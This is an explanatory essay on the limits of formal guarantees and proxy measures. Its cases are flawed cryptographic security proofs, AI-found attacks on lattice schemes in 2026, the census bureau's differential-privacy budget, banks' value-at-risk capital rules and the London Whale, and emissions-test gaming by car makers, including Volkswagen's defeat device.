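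*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists four parts of a provable-security result: an exact description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker's aims and powers, the assumption that some problem is hard, and the reduction. It gives examples of cryptographers getting each part wrong.

### What a loose reduction guarantees

A reduction is a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. It runs the attack on specially prepared messages and uses the responses to work out the answer to the problem. Such an attack is therefore impossible if nobody can solve the problem.

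The recipe itself costs effort. Suppose an attack takes $T$ operations and the recipe needs $L$ times as many to solve the problem. If every method of solving the problem takes at least $2^{128}$ operations, which cryptographers call 128-bit hardness, then

$$L \times T \ge 2^{128} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{2^{128}}{L}$$

A reduction is tight if $L$ is close to 1. If $L$ is $2^{40}$, about a trillion, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least $2^{88}$ operations. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years for $2^{128}$ operations, but about ten years for $2^{88}$.

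Bernstein (2024) describes a loss of this kind in a common way of strengthening encryption schemes. The best theorems allow an attacker's chance of success to rise by a factor of about $2q$, where $q$ is the maximum number of times the attacker computes certain hash functions, which scramble data into short fixed-length strings. If $q$ is $2^{39}$, about 550 billion, the factor is already $2^{40}$.

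A loose reduction is not evidence that an attack exists, and the best known attack on the scheme may still take $2^{128}$ operations. But the evidence for 128-bit security is then that nobody has found a better attack, and the theorem adds little to it. For this reduction to guarantee 128-bit security, designers would have to start from a problem with 168-bit hardness, which usually means larger keys and slower software. If they choose key sizes as though the reduction were tight and still advertise a proof, they give the proof more authority than it warrants.

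### Two standards with faulty proofs

The reduction may also contain a mistake. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a method of scrambling a message before encrypting it with a public-key function such as RSA. Their proof was supposed to cover any suitable function, even against attackers who could get other messages decrypted, and OAEP became part of a widely used RSA standard. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup found a gap in the proof and showed that no standard reduction could fill it for every such function.

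Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000) soon repaired the proof for RSA. In *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, they proved OAEP secure if attackers cannot recover even part of the function's input. For RSA, recovering part of the input is essentially as hard as recovering all of it, so the usual assumption was enough. But their reduction has to run the attacker twice, so an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand tries could be used to solve the RSA problem only about once in a million. A comment in Moeller's OAEP code for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, refers programmers to Shoup's paper and gives the conditions under which a proof exists for RSA.

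OCB2, which dates from 2004, encrypts a message with a shared key and lets the recipient detect tampering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. Its security proof relied on a theorem about one of its building blocks, which is secure only when used according to certain rules. OCB2 sometimes broke those rules because of changes that made it faster than its predecessor. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single message could forge another. They noted that many people had believed OCB2 secure because of its proofs. Other researchers soon extended the attack to recover whole messages, and ISO removed the scheme in 2019.

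Specialists took six years to find an error in the published proof for OAEP and 14 years to find one in the proof for OCB2. RSA-OAEP turned out to be sound and OCB2 did not, but until the errors were found, in 2000 and 2018, users of OAEP had no better grounds for trusting its proof than users of OCB2 had.

### The argument over the word "proof"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, had been warning about such cases since 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to security and leads to misleading papers. They later explained that non-specialists take "proof" to mean complete certainty and assume they could not follow the reasoning, so they don't question it. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", but they credit proofs with making designers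 precise and with letting testers concentrate on attacks that a theorem does not rule out.

Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster version of MQV, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, and gave a proof of its security. His proof did not seem to need MQV's check on the public keys, so he left it out, although MQV's designers had included it to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to have flaws, and the same attack worked on some versions of his design.

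The security proof for Bluetooth pairing described a slightly different system from the one that devices used. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and both display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method was secure. In his model, the number depended on the whole of each point, but real devices computed it from the first coordinate alone. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could replace the second coordinate with zero without changing the number. In one attempt out of four, both devices then adopted a key that the intruder knew. The attack worked on every Bluetooth implementation.

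Some leading cryptographers rejected the criticism. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich called the claims in the original article "utterly wrong" and blamed misconceptions about theoretical research. The dispute resumed in 2012, when Koblitz and Menezes described a "fundamental flaw" in Bellare's 2006 proof for HMAC, a common method of authenticating messages. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collects the reactions. Bellare objected to the word "flaw", and Lindell insisted there was no error. Jonathan Katz wrote that many researchers were concerned about Menezes's invitation to speak at Eurocrypt, a leading conference.

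The HMAC disagreement was about algorithms that exist but that nobody can write down. A hash function turns an unlimited number of inputs into a limited number of outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output. A short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, even if nobody will ever find it. Bellare's proof allowed algorithms of this kind, which is legitimate mathematics, so Lindell was right that it contained no error. But the proof's assumption must then hold against these algorithms too, and years of failed attacks are evidence only about algorithms that people can find. Koblitz and Menezes were therefore right that the practical guarantee was weaker than it looked.

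### Hardness assumptions under attack in 2026

Even when a reduction is correct and tight, users have to believe the underlying problem is hard. The evidence is mostly that capable people have tried to solve it and failed. In 2026 AI systems also began trying to solve such problems.

In July an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the estimated number of operations needed to break one version, HAWK-512, fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$, which still makes the attack impractical.

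A larger result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. NIST's lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are meant to resist quantum computers. They rely on the difficulty of recovering secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error, a problem equivalent to finding a particular point in a grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small, the standards use structured lattices, in which the numbers in the equations repeat in a pattern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

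One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Its cost depends on the size of each patterned block, the degree $n$, and on the number of blocks, the rank $k$. For a fixed rank the cost grows roughly as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

which is far slower than anyone expected. The formula does not give the cost of breaking a real system, because it hides large constants. If those constants were all 1, a degree of 256 would give $256^8 = 2^{64}$ operations, which is within reach of a large group of computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before publication and estimated the actual cost. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it is far above $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks are much cheaper,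 and those are already far out of reach.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also add security in a way that helps the attacker less. They keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank, while the new algorithm's advantage appears as the degree increases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not know this when he first reacted to the paper, which was still unreleased. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded from its title that the structured problems could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". He recalled asking in 2022, when NIST chose its standards, why it did not accept larger keys in return for less structure. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the update Aaronson added once the paper was out, in which he wrote that the cost also rises exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

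The other three papers support lattice cryptography. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model tried, just as the strength of a clean test record depends on the number of trials. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the proof checker Lean confirmed the papers' proofs, and that AI models compared the formal statements with the papers.

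On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". CIRG's estimate of the computing resources required supports that confidence against the published attack. It gives less assurance about the coming decades, for which the standards are also meant to protect data, because CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and does not know whether they will extend to practical systems. NIST nevertheless told organisations to speed up their move to the new standards, and CIRG also advised against delay. A far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs could break the older systems, so the new standards are the better choice even if they prove easier to break than claimed.

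To limit the damage from a wrong assumption, CIRG recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Many systems already do this. According to Martin, ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

In another case, outsiders have less information. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

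### What differential privacy promises

The US Census Bureau has to publish tables about the population, but the law forbids it to publish data that identify individuals. For the 2010 census it protected people's identities partly by swapping some households' records between places, at a rate it kept secret. To test this protection, the Bureau's staff later used the published tables to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 309 million residents, and 46% of the records were exactly right. By matching the records to commercial data, they correctly identified 52 million people. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data, replied that guessing at random would also have produced many of the matches.

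The Bureau decided to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had introduced in 2006. The agency adds random noise to its counts, so that a block with 30 residents might appear to have 28 or 33. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the noisy method of producing tables. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

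$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. A small epsilon means the published tables would have been almost as likely if any one person had given different answers.

The definition also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's answers and wants to know whether one person's answer is A or B. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities above, so the odds can change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If an agency publishes several sets of tables, their epsilons add up.

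### The census bureau's epsilon

The theorem holds for every value of epsilon, so someone has to choose one. In June 2021 the Bureau announced that its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, had set epsilon, the privacy budget, at 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Earlier demonstration versions had used much smaller budgets, but people who relied on census data had complained that those versions were too inaccurate.

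The table shows the most an attacker could learn under each budget if the attacker starts with odds of one to a million that a person has some trait.

| Budget | Epsilon | Largest change in odds | Odds afterwards, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict budget, for comparison | 1 | 2.7 times | 1 to 370,000 |
| Early demonstration data | 4.5 | 90 times | 1 to 11,000 |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 12.2 | 199,000 times | 1 to 5 |
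| Published redistricting data | 19.61 | 328 million times | 328 to 1 |

At 19.61, an attacker's confidence in a guess could rise from one in a million to near certainty without exceeding the theorem's bound. The exact guarantee is slightly weaker, because the Bureau's version of the definition allows about a one-in-10-billion probability of exceeding that bound.

Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would give it false population counts for drawing its electoral districts. The Bureau published exact totals for whole states but added noise to the figures for smaller areas. Sixteen other states supported Alabama. In June a three-judge federal panel refused to block the method, holding that the challenge was premature because the data had not been published, and Alabama dropped the case in September. The lawsuit was about accuracy, so no court decided whether a budget of 19.61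 gave people enough privacy.

Specialists disagree about how much protection the census privacy budget gives. McSherry said in 2017, of Apple's use of differential privacy, that values of epsilon much above one offer little reassurance. Defenders of the census budget argue that the bound describes the worst case, in which the attacker already knows everyone else's answers, and that the Bureau spread the budget over many tables and areas. Only about 4% of the budget for data about people went to individual blocks. Under the Bureau's accounting rules, that share corresponds to an epsilon of about 3, so an attacker who knew a person's neighbourhood could improve the odds of identifying the exact block by a factor of only about 20.

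The defenders may well be right that the data are much safer than 19.61 suggests. But their case depends on how the Bureau distributed the noise and on what real attackers know, and calling the data "differentially private" establishes neither. The Bureau could have used the same term at 4.5 or at 19.61, although the bound is 3.6 million times weaker at 19.61. Differential privacy also protects against less than many people suppose. In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues predicted people's race from their names and addresses about as accurately with the Bureau's noisy demonstration data as with the 2010 figures. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the predictions use patterns across whole neighbourhoods and changing one person's record would hardly affect them.

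The Bureau published its epsilon and its code, so critics could calculate how weak the formal bound was. They could not do this for the 2010 census, because the Bureau kept its swapping rate secret. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public register in which every organisation that uses differential privacy would record its epsilon and the reasons for choosing it.

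## How banks' own risk models became the legal measure of their risk

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate the risk figure that determines how much capital they must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper, so a lower risk figure saves them money.

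Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of occasions. Suppose a bank works out how its current holdings would have performed on each of the last 1,000 trading days, and finds that it would have lost $20 million or more on ten of them. Its one-day VaR at the 99% level is then $20 million, and it expects to lose more than that on about one day in 100. VaR does not show how much more, so it would be the same whether the worst of the ten days cost $24 million or $500 million.

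### The 1996 amendment

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, sets international standards for bank capital. Its 1988 accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by broad category, but did not explicitly require capital against falls in the prices of the shares, bonds and currencies that banks trade. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for these risks. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996).

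A bank that used its own model had to calculate VaR every day at the 99% level, for a ten-day holding period, from at least a year of data. It could get the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. It then held three times the average of the last 60 days' figures, or the previous day's figure if that was higher. For the bank in the example, in millions of dollars, the requirement is

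$$20 \times \sqrt{10} \times 3 \approx 190$$

Some banks objected that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee answered that extreme price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past can be a poor guide, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It gave no calculation for the figure of three. The multiplier was a judgment about how far to distrust the banks' figures, and much of the rule's safety depended on it. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) required banks with large trading risks to use their own VaR models.

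### Counting the bad days

Reactor analysts had no core melts to check their estimates against, but a bank learns every evening whether it has lost more than its one-day VaR. Supervisors call such a day an exception, and comparing the figures with the results is backtesting. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), banks count their exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three. The count puts the bank in one of three zones, and the Committee published the odds of each count for accurate and inaccurate models:

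| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the VaR really covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The 43.9% is the chance of four or fewer exceptions when each day has a 2% chance of being one:

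$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{250-k} \approx 0.439$$

A bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as it claims has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone, with no penalty. Using 1,000 days of data, with the boundary drawn in the same way, would reduce that chance to about 10%, but a bank's holdings and the markets both change a good deal in four years.

UBS had four exceptions in 2021 and kept its multiplier of three, according to *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*. A fifth within 12 months would have raised the multiplier. Exactly four exceptions in a year are slightly more likely with a model that covers losses on 98% of days (17.7%) than with an accurate 99% model (13.4%).

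The Committee acknowledged that the test had limited power to distinguish good models from bad ones. It preferred a clear but imperfect rule to "a purely judgmental standard", much as Porter would have predicted. Failing to detect a model with 98% coverage instead of the required 99% may not matter much. If daily results followed a normal distribution, that model's VaR would be about 12% too low, and the multiplier easily covers that error.

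Other weaknesses were more serious. The count gives a loss just above the VaR the same weight as one ten times larger, though supervisors may consider the size when they decide on a penalty. It also tests only the one-day figure, while capital depends on the ten-day one. The Committee thought a ten-day test would mean little, because banks change their positions so much in that time. Finally, the count assumes that the 250 days are independent, although bad days in markets tend to come together. A critic in *Panel Discussion* singled out this assumption when the rules were new.

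### UBS in 2007

Exceptions, days when a bank's loss exceeded its value-at-risk (VAR) figure, clustered in the third quarter of 2007, as the American subprime mortgage market collapsed. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports 16 at UBS and seven at Credit Suisse, both at the 99% level, where a bank should expect fewer than one a quarter. Bear Stearns had ten at the 95% level, where about three are normal. If UBS's model had been accurate and its exceptions independent from day to day, the chance of 16 or more in a quarter would have been about three in a billion billion.

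These were UBS's first exceptions since 1998. An accurate 99% model should have produced about 20 in that time, so UBS's VaR had probably been too high in calm markets before it became far too low in the crisis. The test penalises only too many exceptions, so UBS had a perfect record until just before the model failed. The Basel Committee had seen part of the problem in 1996, when it warned that a short run of data from an unusually stable period could make risk look very low.

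The penalty was also small compared with the error. Ten exceptions raised the multiplier from three to four, which increased the capital requirement by a third, and further exceptions added nothing.

UBS lost SFr20.9 billion in 2008, mainly on American property assets, and admitted that its risk control systems had failed (*UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*). The Swiss banking supervisor, the SFBC, accepted in its *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) that nobody could have foreseen how fast the crisis would unfold, but held the bank responsible for "risk assessment failures". VaR was only one of the bank's risk control systems, and the exceptions do not show how much of the loss a better VaR figure would have prevented.

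### The London Whale

A bank's risk model failed in 2007 because the market changed. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a different case from 2012, in which JPMorgan changed its own model.

The bank's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of excess deposits. Its London traders also held such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, that their deals became known as the London Whale trades. The relevant VaR was a 95% figure that the bank reported to investors and used for its internal limits, separate from the 99% figure used to set capital.

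On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed the office's VaR above its limit of $95 million and the whole bank's above its limit of $125 million. The bank remained over its limit for four days. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank, when managers could have ordered the traders to cut their positions. The email requesting approval said that a new model, due by the end of the month, would cut the office's VaR by 44%. The bank approved that model on 30 January. For the office's holdings on 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million.

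The traders had a reasonable argument for changing the model. The bank's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR on any day in the previous year, when they should have done so on 12 or 13 days, which suggests that the old figure was too high. But the new model was badly made. Its designer, Patrick Hagan, had never built a VaR model before. He worked under pressure from the head of the trading operation and typed data into spreadsheets by hand each day. One of the calculation errors probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices varied. The bank's reviewers normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but they approved this one after limited testing, before the problems they had found were fixed.

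The bank considered lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but left it at $95 million. The traders then tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. On 6 April the new model put the office's risk at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million. The bank went back to the old model in May. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The bank had sent copies of its emails about the new model to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which asked no questions at the time.

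The same office was also trying to reduce the legal measure of its risk. In December 2011 the head of the trading operation proposed cutting its risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by $13 billion. About $7 billion of that would come from changing models, which at the 8% minimum ratio would have lowered its required capital by about $560 million without the office selling any contracts.

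A newer measure, which regulators had introduced after the financial crisis, did show the growing risk. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe stress, and in the seven weeks to late February it rose from about $2 billion to $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck, but the bank's own modelling experts had correctly traced the jump to the growth of the portfolio.

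### Models that change the market

Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied the VIPER dispute, has argued that traders who rely on a financial model change the prices it is supposed to describe. His main example is a formula for pricing options. Prices on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, fitted the formula better once traders used it, and worse after the 1987 crash.

His argument applies to VaR because banks have to keep it within limits. Suppose several banks hold the same shares, each at its limit, and prices begin to swing twice as widely. Each bank's VaR doubles, so each has to sell half its shares or find more capital. The sales push prices down and make them swing more, which raises every bank's VaR again. A figure that would be harmless in one bank can therefore make markets less stable when every bank uses it. It is hard to say how much this contributed to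 the losses of 2007 and 2008, since banks would also have sold falling assets for other reasons.

The London Whale case supports a narrower point, but it is better documented. VaR relies on past price changes to show what the bank could lose, but JPMorgan's positions were so large that selling them would have moved the price. One of the office's senior managers warned on 1 March that if it had to reduce the portfolio, "we will not be able to defend our positions".

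Defenders of the models can reply that the earlier rules were much cruder. A ratio based on the size of a bank's holdings treats a bank that owns $100 million of shares the same as one that owns those shares and has also agreed to sell them at a fixed price. A VaR model gives the second bank a figure near zero, as it should. The 1996 rules also required banks to measure trading risk every day and to meet standards for how they managed it.

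This is a good defence against the 1988 accord, but regulators could also have used the standard formula as a lower limit on what the models produced. The Committee did this in 1996 only for the risk particular to a single company's shares or bonds, where a bank's model could cut the charge by no more than half.

### Stressed figures, averages and floors

Basel 2.5, the first package of repairs, added a second capital charge called stressed VaR. Banks calculate it from a period of severe losses, such as 2007–2008, regardless of recent market conditions. This deals with the calm-data problem and weakens MacKenzie's loop, since this part of the requirement doesn't jump when prices start to swing. However, stressed VaR cannot represent a kind of crisis that has not happened yet.

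The next package, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Two banks might each have a 99% VaR of $20 million, meaning that each loses at least that much on ten days in 1,000. One loses an average of $22 million on those days. The other loses $20 million on nine of them and $500 million on the tenth, an average of $68 million. Their VaR is the same, but the second bank has a higher expected shortfall, provided the $500 million loss is in the data. The rule averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, rather than the 1% used in this example.

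Under the new standard, according to Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, supervisors approve models one trading desk at a time, and a revised standard formula serves as both a fallback and a floor. The final Basel rules set the floor at 72.5% of the standard formulas' result for the whole bank. With that floor, a bank that halved its risk figure by redesigning a model would reduce its capital requirement by much less than half. The count of exceptions remains, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* extends it to individual desks.

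Governments have adopted the package unevenly. In March 2026 American regulators proposed to stop letting the largest banks use internal models to calculate capital for anything except market risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). For market risk, banks could still use models, with expected shortfall replacing VaR and a standard formula as a fallback (Federal Reserve (2026)). The regulators rejected the floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Comments closed on 18 June, and Mayer Brown expected final rules later in the year (*US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026)).

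The European Union has postponed its version twice, to 1 January 2027, and in June 2026 it temporarily eased the rules so that European banks would not face stricter terms than their competitors (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments*, 2026). One of the new checks compares the profits and losses a risk model predicts with those implied by the bank's own books. For three years, failing this check will not raise a European bank's capital requirement. The United Kingdom plans to apply the standard formula in 2027 and the rules for models in 2028.

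Where the new rules already apply, some banks, including UBS and the Bank of Montreal, have dropped their own models and chosen the standard formula (Wood 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's relief has changed few minds (Bautzer 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). Even with a softer, US-style reform, risk managers expect only a few more trading desks to use models (Wilkes 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

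During the Committee's 1995 consultation on the rules, banks warned that a multiplier of three might leave them little reason to use models. Three decades later, the tests and the floor seem to have had that effect. The banks' choices could mean either that models always appealed to them mainly because they required less capital, or that getting a good model approved now costs more than it is worth.

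## When a test score replaces the outcome it stands for

A proxy is a measurable quantity that regulators use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because they cannot measure the outcome before they have to decide. Proxies fail in two main ways. A company may learn to improve its score without improving the outcome, much as a bank can cut its risk figure by redesigning its model. Or the proxy may never have been linked closely enough to the outcome, and so misleads regulators even if everyone is honest. European car testing is a well-measured example of the first failure, and a trial of heart drugs in the 1980s is the standard example of the second.

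### Cars tuned to the laboratory

Since 2009 the European Union has set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. The emissions figure comes from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Until 2017 that pattern was the New European Driving Cycle, about 20 minutes of gentle driving at an average of 34 km/h. Anyone who repeats the test should get the same number, so the test has the mechanical objectivity that Porter describes.

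Under the limits, official emissions fell by about 3% a year, compared with about 1% before, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official values with fuel records for 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Over that period the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while the estimated average on the road fell by only 10%, from 182 to 163.

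The gap grew in large part because of choices that the test rules allowed, not because driving habits changed. Before a test, the manufacturer reports how much resistance the car meets from the air and its tyres, and technicians set the rollers to match. Independent laboratories measured more resistance than manufacturers had reported, and one analysis attributed over a third of the gap to this difference. Another attributed more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model.

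The gap stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met one target and the next was not due until 2020. This is consistent with the targets driving the gap, but Tietge and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may have used up the loopholes and that falling sales of diesel cars played a part. A manufacturer that reported realistic values was at a competitive disadvantage because it had to spend more on engineering to meet the same target.

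### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loopholes. American regulators also test cars on rollers for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove the cars on five routes through Californian cities, motorways and hills, and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except in the hills.

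Both high-emitting cars passed when the researchers had them tested in the laboratory, and neither showed fault codes. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, and warned that three cars were too few to draw conclusions about diesels in general. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

The university's results led American and Californian regulators to investigate. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained a defeat device, software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, running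 time and air pressure among the clues the software used. Speed and steering could reveal a test because a car on rollers follows a published speed pattern and nobody needs to steer it.

Volkswagen's laboratory emissions readings were accurate, but they measured an engine setting that drivers almost never got. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of larger settlements over the cars themselves. A fixed procedure published in advance makes a test fair, but it also makes the test easy to recognise, which is a worry about AI benchmarks too.

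### Road tests for one pollutant, meters for another

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. The European Union was already preparing a road test for NOx. A study by the ICCT (2014) had shown the need for one, finding that 15 modern diesel cars, measured over 97 trips, emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Since September 2019 most new cars have had to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory. The rules at first let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, then 1.43 times and later 1.1 times. Traffic and weather differ on every trip, so software cannot identify the test from a fixed speed pattern, although manufacturers can still design for the range of conditions that the rules allow.

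Europe has no road limit for cars' CO2 emissions. Manufacturers' targets still depend on the laboratory value, although since 2021 new cars have carried meters that record how much fuel they burn. Europe has replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, and Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) show in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that this narrowed the gap between laboratory and road values. Among German drivers who log their fuel on Spritmonitor.de, the gap was about 37% for cars registered in 2016 under the old cycle and 11–12% for those registered in 2021–2023 under the new one.

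The gap for petrol and diesel cars is larger in the meter data, at 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023, probably because the meters also cover company cars, which drivers tend to use harder. Between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars fell by 28% and estimated real emissions by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from the spread of battery cars. Without them, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated real emissions by 1%.

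### The plug-in hybrid assumption

The largest remaining gap between rated and actual emissions depends more on an assumption about owners than on the laboratory test. A plug-in hybrid runs on a battery or an engine, so its official rating uses a utility factor, an estimate of the share of distance that people drive on electricity. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre with the engine running and none on the battery, a utility factor of 80% gives it a rating of 30 grams. But if its owner seldom charges it and drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, it emits an average of 105 grams.

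Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a campaign group's analysis of meter data from 220,000 cars, found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. For those registered in 2023, the figures were 138 and 28, so the official average improved while the real one got worse. Conventional cars averaged 169. The campaigners have an interest in the result, but Díaz and colleagues also found real emissions about five times the official value for 2023.

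The European Commission planned to correct the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed freezing the factor until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, saying this would give manufacturers time to invest in better vehicles, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states or the European Parliament can still object. Regulators now have direct measurements of the outcome from hundreds of thousands of cars, but they are proposing to keep an assumption that those measurements contradict. The utility factor has kept its authority because changing it would make the targets harder to meet.

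### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have them are more likely to die. Doctors therefore often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, as *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) explains. Nobody had tested whether the drugs kept patients alive. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987 at 27 medical centres.

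Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave every patient the drugs to see whose extra heartbeats they suppressed. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue on a drug or receive a placebo. The proxy had therefore improved in every patient in the main trial, which gave the drugs the best possible chance to show a benefit.

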